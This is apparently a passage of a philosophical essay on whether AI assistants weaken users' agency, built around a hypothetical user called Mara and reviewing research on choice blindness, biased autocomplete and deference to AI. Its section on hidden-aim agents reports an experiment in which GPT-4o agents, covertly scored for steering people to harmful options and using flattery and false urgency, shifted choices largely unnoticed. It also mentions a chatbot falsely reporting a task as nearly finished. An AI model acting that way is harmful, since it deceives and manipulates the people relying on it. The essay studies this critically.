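People who use chatbots every day often say they feel more capable as a result. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in 2025 (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin), 40 of whom mainly used ChatGPT. The main participants recorded three notable experiences with AI in a video diary, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve also had a follow-up interview, and four in each country had a further interview together with a friend or relative.

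Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. The gains included completing tasks, organising thoughts, managing emotions, dealing with other people and navigating institutions. A father in Singapore, for instance, used a chatbot to learn about autism so that he could judge the clinicians treating his son.

These gains often mattered more to people than errors did. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, which she said had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

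People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, while some who were already secure and confident reported none. Those who doubted their own judgment deferred more to the chatbot. One of them, Lila, kept revising work emails because she believed whatever ChatGPT wrote must be better than what she could write.

Beacock and colleagues measured perceived agency, and they warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken later ability. Rhonda's percentages, for example, describe how she feels. The study had no comparison group and recruited people who had already chosen to use AI daily, so it can't show that AI caused the changes. Google funded it, and several of its authors work there. The findings do make it hard to maintain that people experience reliance on AI mainly as a loss of control, and the father's example is a plausible case of real help.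 But they can't show whether these users' actions followed from their own reasoning more often than before.

### Accountability and the maker's interests

A friend who talks Mara into a bad job has to face her afterwards. She can ask why he said what he did, and he may apologise or lose her trust. Sal, a medical student in the study by Beacock and colleagues, confronted a chatbot that had given him a false figure while advising him on investments. When he demanded to know how it would avoid letting him down again, it replied with a fire emoji.

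Zhang and Varshney think this difference is fundamental. In their view, a sailor can defer to a captain and keep his agency because the captain is a conscious being who can give and take reasons. An AI system cannot do this, so a user who relies on it knows less about what she is doing and cannot refer the question "Why?" to anyone else.

This asks too much of helpers. The same sailor relies on a compass and the cook relies on a recipe book, though neither tool can respond. It also doesn't seem to matter to Mara's reasoning whether her adviser is conscious. If the assistant accurately explains how the pay compares with the hours, she can act on that. Westlund's requirement applies to Mara, who has to answer for taking the job, and not to the assistant.

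An assistant might still make it less likely that anyone will ask her to answer for her choices. Angela, another participant in the study, said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". A friend might say that a plan sounds foolish. If the assistant that replaces the friend never does, Angela might rarely have to answer for her choices, even if she remains willing to.

The maker's interests are the more serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries variations of a platform and keeps those that increase a target, such as purchases or time spent. It could settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody intended this. A friend might also want Mara to turn down a job because it would leave her less time for him, but she knows him and can allow for that. She usually can't know what targets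 have shaped an assistant's advice, so she is like the buyer whose lawyer secretly works for the seller.

Companies have some reason to give good advice, since they want customers to come back. But Rhonda's loyalty suggests this is weak protection, because people may come back after serious failures as long as they feel more capable overall.

### Could Mara answer for accepting?

On the relational view, a letter the assistant writes can be Mara's own act, but only if it carries out her decision. The swapped letter does not carry out her decision, so accepting the job was not an exercise of her agency through the assistant.

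Mara's reliance on the false salary closely resembles Clark and Chalmers's example of Twin Otto, who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He walks to the wrong street, but he does so because of what he believes and wants. Mara accepted for the same kind of reason. But Twin Otto made the error himself, while hers came from a system someone else built, so she has a complaint against its maker.

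Friends change one another's values through praise, so on the relational view, Mara's new value isn't objectionable just because praise led to it. Suppose her sister asks why her career now matters more to her than her evenings. If Mara can take the question seriously and would reconsider if her answer seemed weak, she is autonomous on Westlund's account. Taking the question seriously includes being open to the possibility that the assistant praised her because praise keeps users talking.

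The relational view is most useful for the skipped decision, which is the hardest case for the other views. Mara's sister asks why she accepted a job that will take up most of her evenings for so little extra money. Mara might reply that the assistant had given good advice about two earlier offers, that she had told it how much she valued her time, and that she may have been wrong to trust it on this one. On this view, she exercised her agency in accepting the job, even though the advice was bad, because she had reasons to rely on the assistant for this kind of question and treats the choice as hers to defend. The buyer likewise exercises her agency when a competent lawyer misses a clause.

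If she had never mentioned her evenings, she had asked the assistant to judge something it could not judge. Her reliance was careless, but she could recognise this as soon as her sister asked, and could still answer for it.

Mara might instead say, "You'd have to ask the assistant." She could also type in her sister's question and read out a fluent reply, which would sound like an answer but leave out her own judgment. This is the deep deference that Westlund describes. Mara still accepted the job intentionally, and perhaps for a reason. But her own view of the job played no part in her taking it, and she does not think it should have.

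## Do people notice when the link is broken?

In all four versions of her story, Mara sends her acceptance without noticing anything wrong. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats this kind of unawareness as the defining feature of manipulation, which it calls hidden influence, or "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". If the same test applied to the link between reasoning and action, the link would break whenever an influence was hidden from Mara, and only then.

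Susser and colleagues imagine a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She could argue that summer shoppers come in the evenings, so staying would earn the team more commission. She could also offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who goes home. Even the threat, like the mugger's, would work through the team's own decision-making. But if she threatens them and has no power to sack anyone, the team know that she is influencing them but are mistaken about how. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation.

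Awareness matters so much on this account because a person who knows about an influence can allow for it. Mara can discount a compliment if she knows that the assistant compliments everyone. She doesn't need to understand the influence completely. Few smokers know the psychology behind the graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but they can guess who put them there and why. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers, that guess would be wrong, and the influence would be hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense.

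### Open guilt and secret help

The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that blatant guilt trips are manipulative. Suppose Mara is offered a job, and her mother sighs that she gave up her own career to raise Mara and that it would be a pity to see another chance go to waste. Mara recognises at once what her mother is doing, but she feels guilty anyway and takes the job.

Susser and colleagues reply that this isn't manipulation. If Mara couldn't resist the guilt, her mother coerced her. If she could have resisted but gave in, she acted for a bad reason. Either way, she knew what was going on and the decision was hers. In a shorter 2019 article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the same three writers suggest that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one.

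They may be right about the word "manipulation", but knowing about a motive does not give a person control over it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows about his craving, and it still moves him to act against his judgment. If Mara concluded that her mother's sigh was no reason to take the job, and took it anyway, her reasoning had no effect on her choice either. She might also know she felt guilty without knowing how much the guilt was affecting her, for example by making the salary look better than it had the day before.

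The opposite case is help that goes unnoticed. A woman who loves martinis but worries about her weight plans to spend the evening drinking, though she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that she will probably see them. She reads the articles and decides not to drink, but doesn't know that her friends planned it. Susser and colleagues say that the friends manipulated her, even though they steered her towards a decision she agrees is better. They also think it is plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, although the benefits might justify it.

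The friends' plan may be disrespectful, but it doesn't seem to have broken the link. Assuming the articles were accurate, they gave the woman information relevant to an aim she already had, and she used it to decide. She just didn't know why the articles had appeared. The cafeteria case is less clear, because the height of a shelf is not a reason to choose a salad.

Susser and colleagues would not see this as a problem for their account, because they allow that a manipulated person can still decide rationally. They also count an influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it. A software fault that turned Mara's refusal into an acceptance would therefore not count as manipulation, even though it would leave her just as unaware as a deliberate swap and break the link between her reasoning and her action just as thoroughly. Their account describes a wrong that one person does to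 another, so we can't use it to determine whether someone's reasoning led to her action.

Noticing still matters because people can often correct a fault once they have seen it. Familiar technology makes faults harder to see. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that someone using a hammer attends to the nail and thinks about the hammer only if it fails. Susser applies this to a fitness app, Garmin Connect. When a user has walked less than usual, the app shows her a graph and ten healthy work habits, one of which is an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. She is thinking about her steps rather than about what the app's maker wants to sell her.

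### Swapped photographs and swapped answers

Psychologists have tested how well people notice when they get something other than what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter handed each participant a photograph after the choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

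*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants spotted only 13% of the swaps immediately, and 26% including those they mentioned later. They detected 36% when they had unlimited time to choose, and about 20% when they had two or five seconds. Their explanations for the swapped faces were no less certain or specific than those for faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Johansson and Hall's team named the effect "choice blindness".

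In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with answers written by AI. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and Wu tested how stable those judgments are. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. They could not see the two answers side by side. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

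One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose the one that said the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people had come to associate it with the devil. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information", citing its statement about brightness.

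That statement appeared only in the answer the participant had turned down, so it cannot be why they chose the other one. In Davidson's terms, the participant gave a reason that makes sense of a choice but did not cause the choice they made. Psychologists call this confabulation, and people who confabulate need not be lying. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Wu describes one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their preference by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

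Another reading of the Lucifer case is that the participant changed their mind. They may have had only a slight preference at first, then found the second answer convincing when they reread it under a heading that called it their choice. They would then be right about why they liked it now and wrong only in thinking they had liked it all along.

### Noticing without saying so

The 91% figure may not apply directly to Mara, because Wu's participants had no stake in the questions and were reading unfamiliar text, while Mara knows her own evenings well and will have to live with her decision. Wu reports that when researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, participants detected between a third and a half of the changes. People seem to notice more when they already hold a view, though they still miss many changes. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness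 to occur* notes that researchers have also found the effect in consumer choices and reports of medical symptoms.

Wu's data also suggest that participants were less blind than the headline figure implies. Of the 182 justifications that did not mention a swap, only 42 drew on the answer on the screen. Another 69 matched the participant's original answer, which was no longer visible, so many participants must have remembered something about their real choice. The other 71 were too vague to match with either answer. Nine people who had not objected to any of their swaps also described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

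In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that participants in these experiments often notice a swap but don't report it. They asked 41 people to judge which of two photographs was more beautiful, swapped eight of each person's choices, and measured the size of their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, they identified 84.45% of the swapped pairs and rarely picked one that had not been swapped. Their pupils had widened at the swapped photographs even when they didn't report the swap.

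Ten participants reported no swaps during the experiment. Nine of them said afterwards they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. One person reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained the choice anyway. Several of the people who reported only some of the swaps had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key.

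All 41 participants claimed to have noticed the swaps once they knew about them, but this is weak evidence because few people like to admit that a trick fooled them. Wider pupils may also mean only that the brain registered a mismatch without the person noticing. The memory test is more convincing because it would be hard to pick out most of the swapped pairs, with so few mistakes, without having registered at the time which picture had appeared.

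Part of the gap between the two experiments may come from how the researchers counted detections. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original picture as noticing the swap, while Wu required an explicit objection. If Wu had also counted all 69 justifications that matched the original answer as detections, the detection rate would have risen from 9% to 43.5%. That is an upper limit, because someone can remember what she liked about her original answer without realising that it has been replaced.

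Silently noticing a fault doesn't help much if it doesn't change what the person does. Suppose Mara sees an odd phrase in the letter, such as "I look forward to joining you", and assumes that it is a standard courtesy or that she worded her instruction badly. She has detected the fault in the same way Grassi's participants did, but the acceptance still goes out.

### Recalling the choice before seeing the result

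Petitmengin and colleagues found a way to help people detect more swaps. They repeated Johansson and Hall's experiment with 30 people and swapped three photographs for each. For two of the swaps, they asked participants to look at the photograph and explain their choice, as in the original study. For the third, they returned the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

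The interviewer asked the participant to return in memory to the moment they saw the two photographs and describe what happened, step by step. She never asked why they had chosen the face. A typical question was which part of the face on the right they had looked at first. When a participant drifted into general explanations, she brought them back to what they had done. One participant recalled comparing the faces by mentally laying the first over the second "like a tracing".

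Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. These totals include swaps that participants identified only when questioned at the end of the experiment. They spotted 8 of the 25 immediately after an interview, compared with 5 of the 48 without one.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes if they have expert guidance. Their results support a narrower claim, because detecting a swap requires a person to remember which face she chose, but not why she chose it. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer gave no hints about the faces, but they couldn't exclude every unspoken cue. And because participants spent much longer on the interviewed choices, some of the improvement may have come from the extra time and attention rather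 than the method of questioning.

Even the narrower result is useful for Mara, because she only needs to remember which way she decided. In the ordinary version of the experiment, participants try to recall their choice with the wrong photograph in front of them. The interview let people rebuild the memory first. Mara could do something similar by writing "decline, because of the evenings" before she opened the assistant's draft. None of these studies tested such a brief reminder, but it would at least give her something to check the letter against.

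### Agents with a hidden aim

In choice blindness experiments, the researchers change the outcome after the person has chosen. An AI system can also influence the choice itself. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 233 people. Some participants considered three hypothetical shopping problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a fixed budget, and others considered three emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

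All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. A manipulative agent had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A strategy-enhanced agent had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery and false urgency.

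The table shows the share of decisions in which people's preferred option changed, and how many people mentioned signs of influence in their comments afterwards.

| Problem and agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved towards the good option | People who mentioned influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Shopping, manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Shopping, strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
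| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional, manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, strategy-enhanced | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.8% |

The manipulative agents roughly doubled harmful changes in the shopping problems and more than tripled them in the emotional ones. Yet between 76% and 87% of the people who used these agents described them as helpful. (Users of biased autocomplete are often unaware of its influence too.)

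Participants could read everything the agents wrote, and most of it would have passed a fact-check. In the shopping problems, the strategy-enhanced agent made up information in only 3.9% of its replies. It much more often described how pleasant the product would be to own (29.8%) or drew attention away from the drawbacks (23.1%). Only the scoring system was hidden from participants, and seeing it would have given them a reason to trust the replies less.

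Greater awareness did not clearly protect people. In the shopping problems, more than twice as many participants mentioned influence with the strategy-enhanced agent as with the plain manipulative one, though the difference could be due to chance because the groups were small. Harmful changes were almost equally common with both agents. These comparisons are between whole groups, so they can't show whether the people who noticed the influence were the ones who resisted it.

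The figures for noticing are probably too low. Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their overall impressions, not whether they suspected the agent, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention, like the silent participants in the photograph experiment. The decisions were also imaginary. A person spending her own money might be more suspicious and would have more reason to speak up.

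### A feeling that survives the loss

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) explains why people might still feel in control while they are losing it. It draws on the comparator theory of the sense of agency, in which the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. If someone else lifts her arm, there is no matching prediction, and she doesn't feel that she moved it. The comparison is unconscious, so she is aware only of the resulting feeling. In other theories, including Wegner's, people consciously compare the outcome with what they intended.

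On either theory, the comparison starts once the person has a goal or is already acting, so it does not test where the goal came from. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that a person can't use her sense of agency to detect that someone has manipulated her goals, because she will still feel in control as she pursues them.

This helps to predict which of her problems Mara will discover. She will find out about the swapped letter when the employer writes to welcome her, and about the false salary when she sees her contract or first payslip, because each conflicts with what she expected. There may never be such a conflict after the weeks of praise, since she wants the career, accepts the job and gets what she wanted. The skipped decision may also go unnoticed, since she expected to follow the assistant's advice and did. Swapping the letter breaks the link most clearly, yet it is one of the easiest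 faults to find, so we can learn little about how badly a fault damaged the link from how hard it is to notice.

Mitelut and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems designed to do what people intend will tend to reshape those intentions, so that people have fewer real options but feel just as much in control. They support this with simulations of simple learning programs and predictions about superhuman systems. This claim is much less well supported than their point about the feeling of control, which Moore's example of the crossing buttons also supports.

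### Using self-reports as a measure

*Choice Blindness* (2011), the Lund researchers' summary of their work, warns that experimenters cannot take people's reports at face value when the terms of those reports are what they want to study. This applies to research on AI and agency. If we ask users whether an assistant left them in control, we learn about their sense of agency. The gains that Beacock and colleagues' participants described are evidence of this kind.

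Sabour and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much a user's comments can reveal. Their percentages correspond to 23 of the 154 people who used a manipulative agent, and 1 of the 79 who used a neutral one. Suppose a company gave half its users each kind of assistant and asked for their impressions. At the same rates:

- among users who mentioned influence, about 92% would have had a manipulative assistant;
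- among users who mentioned nothing, about 46% would have had one.

Before reading the comments, we would have guessed 50% for everyone. A complaint is therefore worth investigating, although the 92% depends heavily on a single comment from the neutral group. The lack of a complaint is almost no reassurance. Asking people directly might reveal more, but it could also mislead, because people who learn about a trick from the question may claim they had already noticed it.

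A better method is to record what people would decide, and why, before they use an assistant, and compare this with what they do afterwards. Researchers also need a comparison group, because people sometimes change their minds without being manipulated. Sabour and colleagues had both, so they could detect an influence that most participants never mentioned.

Self-reports are still necessary for some purposes, since only Mara can say how much she values her evenings. They are more useful if she makes them early. If she had written before the weeks of praise that she would not give up her evenings for 60,000, she could see later that her priorities had changed. She would still have to work out whether the praise had disrupted her reasoning or only given her something new to consider.

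## Does shaping someone's reasoning break the link?

After the weeks of praise, Mara accepts the job because of what she now values. Some philosophers would say the link between her reasoning and her action is intact, because the assistant changed only what she reasons from. Others would say that reasoning shaped this much by someone else is no longer hers, so she isn't the source of the action it leads to.

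A calculator still works if someone types in a wrong number and gets a wrong answer, whereas one whose plus key subtracts is broken. The false salary seems like a wrong number. The shifted value is harder to classify because Mara reasons from her values, but they also shape how she reasons by affecting which facts she looks for and how much each one counts.

### Manipulation that works through reason

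Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against many philosophers that a manipulator need not bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities, such as the ability to weigh options against her values and revise her beliefs when she learns something new. In one of Gorin's examples, a politician quotes Scripture, which he doesn't believe, to win over religious voters. He relies on their reasoning, because he needs them to infer that he is like them and to treat that as a reason to vote for him.

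A defender of the usual view could answer that the politician subverted the voters' reasoning, so Gorin considers what "subvert" might mean. It could mean putting someone into a state that stops her from thinking properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But some manipulators only exploit an existing weakness. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to stop demanding a treatment that he considers futile. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides that the treatment is too risky, but she would have insisted on it if he had given her the other figure.

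Perhaps subverting someone's reasoning means keeping it from serving her own ends, as the doctor did with the patient. Gorin replies with the case of Jacques, who has concluded after long reflection that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James did not trick him, and Jacques reasoned properly at every step.

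If Gorin is right, manipulating someone does not necessarily break the link between their reasoning and action. James did something terrible, but Jacques acted on his own reasoning. In the patient's case, however, the two descriptions of the risk contain the same information, so whatever moved her from insisting to refusing was not a reason. This suggests testing the link by changing only how someone presents the reasons and seeing whether the decision changes. Ordinary decisions would often fail this test too, since a doctor has to choose one phrasing, and many patients would respond to it without anyone intending them to.

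The test also misses influence by selection. Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes someone who argues honestly for a conclusion he believes, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because he fears it would lead his listener astray. An assistant could do this to Mara by giving her five good reasons to take the job and never mentioning the hours. She might weigh the five reasons well, however the assistant phrased them, but the information she had to weigh would be incomplete.

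*Interpersonal Manipulation* proposes that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. A company that trains an AI assistant to keep people talking, and checks nothing else, fits this description. Mara would get good advice from that assistant only by luck.

### Direct and indirect routes into the mind

Bublitz and Merkel base their proposed right to mental self-determination on a distinction between indirect and direct interventions in the mind. Indirect interventions, such as arguments, advertisements and insults, reach a person through her senses, and she processes them as she does other experiences. Direct interventions, such as drugs and electrical stimulation, change her mind by acting on her brain. A restaurant would intervene directly by spiking its drinks with an appetite stimulant, and indirectly by putting a photograph of a chocolate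 cake on each table.

Douglas and Forsberg compare a right of this kind to the right to bodily integrity, which is one reason doctors need consent before treating a patient. Bublitz and Merkel argue that direct interventions usually violate the right because the person has no opportunity to control what happens to her mind. They consider indirect interventions usually permissible, partly because people can examine what they see and hear, and partly because others have a right to speak. They also propose a criminal offence covering severe interventions in other people's minds.

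An AI assistant reaches Mara only through words, so its influence on her is always indirect. Words can still get past a person's judgment, as constant repetition does, and Bublitz and Merkel do not treat every indirect influence as harmless. Their reasoning depends on whether the person could exercise control, and whether an influence is direct or indirect is only a rough guide to that. If directness alone decided the matter, none of Mara's four cases would raise a serious question under this right.

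In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Douglas uses a similar idea as the test itself. He argues that people have a right against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. A pill that made Mara ambitious would work whether or not ambition made sense for her, while an argument from her sister would work only if Mara found it convincing.

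The weeks of praise are an intermediate case between the pill and the argument. If the assistant praises every ambition users mention, and the praise alone changed her ranking, the process was insensitive to reasons. If the praise instead reminded her of something she had long wanted, her new ranking came largely from her own judgment.

A right like this could be too broad. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* responds to objections from the bioethicists Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel that familiar rights already cover the wrongs in question and that people have no general duty to leave one another's minds alone. Douglas's test partly avoids the second objection because it permits argument. It still has difficulty with charm, background music and a friend's good mood, which change people's minds without giving them reasons, so it has to rely on the word "significantly" to exclude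 most of them. On the legal side, Istace's *Protecting the mental realm* recommends finding out what existing human rights law protects before creating new rights.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

We can ask how much of a real system's influence comes from the reasons it offers. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026).

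Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some had no help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered questions about their views, mixed with unrelated questions to disguise the study's purpose.

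On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. That average could mean that everyone moved half a point or that half of them moved a full point. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant.

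The second experiment recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Again, the views of people who wrote with the AI moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote without it did not.

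According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

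One could reply that the participants simply learned something. A participant who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a suggestion that executions violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That argument is relevant, and someone who hadn't thought of it might reasonably change her mind.

If the arguments alone had changed people's views, the group that read them in a list should have shifted about as much. It shifted less, so some of the effect probably came from writing with the assistant. But the list group may have skimmed, while those writing with the assistant paid close attention to sentences that appeared in the middle of their own. In that case, the arguments mattered more than the comparison suggests.

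Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, but mentioned three possibilities. People might adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They might take their essays as evidence of what they already thought. Or the assistant's arguments might come to mind more easily when they answer the survey.

These explanations have different implications for the link. Someone who infers her opinion from an essay an AI helped write is treating the AI's words as evidence about herself, so she is mistaken about her own reasoning. If the arguments merely come to mind more easily, she is reasoning normally from a one-sided sample. This last explanation fits the shift among people who accepted no suggestions well, although what they then wrote in their own words could also have influenced them.

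People who kept their new opinions after a warning might have been responding to the arguments, so the failure of the warnings is less damning than it seems. If a biased source asks Mara to take its word for a salary, she should trust the figure less. But learning who suggested an argument about the constitution doesn't make the argument any better or worse. The people who were warned should have looked for arguments on the other side, but the researchers did not measure whether they did.

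The researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions soon after the task. So the experiments show what such a tool can do, but not how much ordinary autocomplete influences people or whether the effect lasts.

### From producing ideas to judging them

To see how the influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people right after they had written about social media with an opinionated assistant. The interviewer replayed each session, paused when a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted one, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

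People normally begin writing by searching their memories for something to say. These writers did too, but a suggestion appeared whenever they paused for a second or two, often before they had finished a thought. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one recalled. Another said it took less effort to read a sentence and decide whether she agreed than to come up with one.

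The writers then judged suggestions mainly by whether they agreed with them. Many accepted a suggestion if it fitted their general view, or at least didn't contradict it, and some then adapted it to their own experience. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". One writer had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion.

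They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the text into 20 topics such as mental health. The topics the assistant suggested strongly predicted what people wrote about, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. So the suggestions also affected what people wrote in their own words.

These writers were still reasoning when they decided whether a sentence was true. But that is a weak filter, because the assistant chose which sentences they judged. A person could agree with ten criticisms of social media, even though she would have thought friendships with people far away mattered more than all of them if she had started from her own experience.

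An assistant could lead Mara to accept the job in the same way, by pointing out that the new employer is growing, her manager would be well known and the work suits her skills. She could be right to agree with each point and still never consider her evenings. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so he knows the original idea was his.

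Not everyone wrote reactively. One participant noticed that the suggestions were suspiciously positive and tried to avoid them, and another typed quickly so that none would appear. The essay also had no consequences for the people who wrote it. Someone deciding whether to change jobs has more reason to think about what the suggestions leave out.

### When people's own judgment changes

Autocomplete may mainly supply material to reason from. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an AI can also change how people judge new cases. In one experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but an AI trained on slightly biased human answers classified about 65% of all the sets as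 more sad.

A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the sets sad. They then worked with the AI for 300 rounds. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the first answers, which people gave before they saw the AI's answer for that set. The share of first answers that were "sad" averaged 56.3%, up from 49.9%, and reached 61.4% by the final block of rounds. When people worked with other humans instead, their bias did not grow in this way.

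This is closer to a faulty plus key than to a wrong number. The AI had told these people nothing about the faces in front of them, but its earlier answers had changed how they saw those faces. If weeks of praise affected Mara similarly, she would weigh every later offer differently, including offers she never discussed with the assistant.

Even so, the participants may have had a reason to change. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from a system one believes is better at the task. A trainee radiologist learns the same way when she adjusts her judgments to match a senior colleague's. The participants' mistake was to trust a biased system, and they could have corrected it if someone had shown them the right answers. Judging faces in half a second is also very different from deciding whether a career matters more than free evenings.

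### Following wrong answers

A person may also let an AI's answer replace her own reasoning. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this "cognitive surrender" and defines it as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper contrasts it with offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole.

Their three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 0.10, but it costs 0.05. Participants worked on seven such puzzles. Those with access to an AI assistant could choose whether to consult it. On randomly selected puzzles, hidden instructions made the assistant give the tempting wrong answer confidently, with a short explanation.

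In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

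The other two experiments, with 485 and 450 people, tested what might change this. One gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The other paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them immediately whether each answer was right.

| Condition | Puzzles solved without the assistant | Wrong answers followed after consulting it |
|---|---|---|
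| First experiment | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 57.7% |

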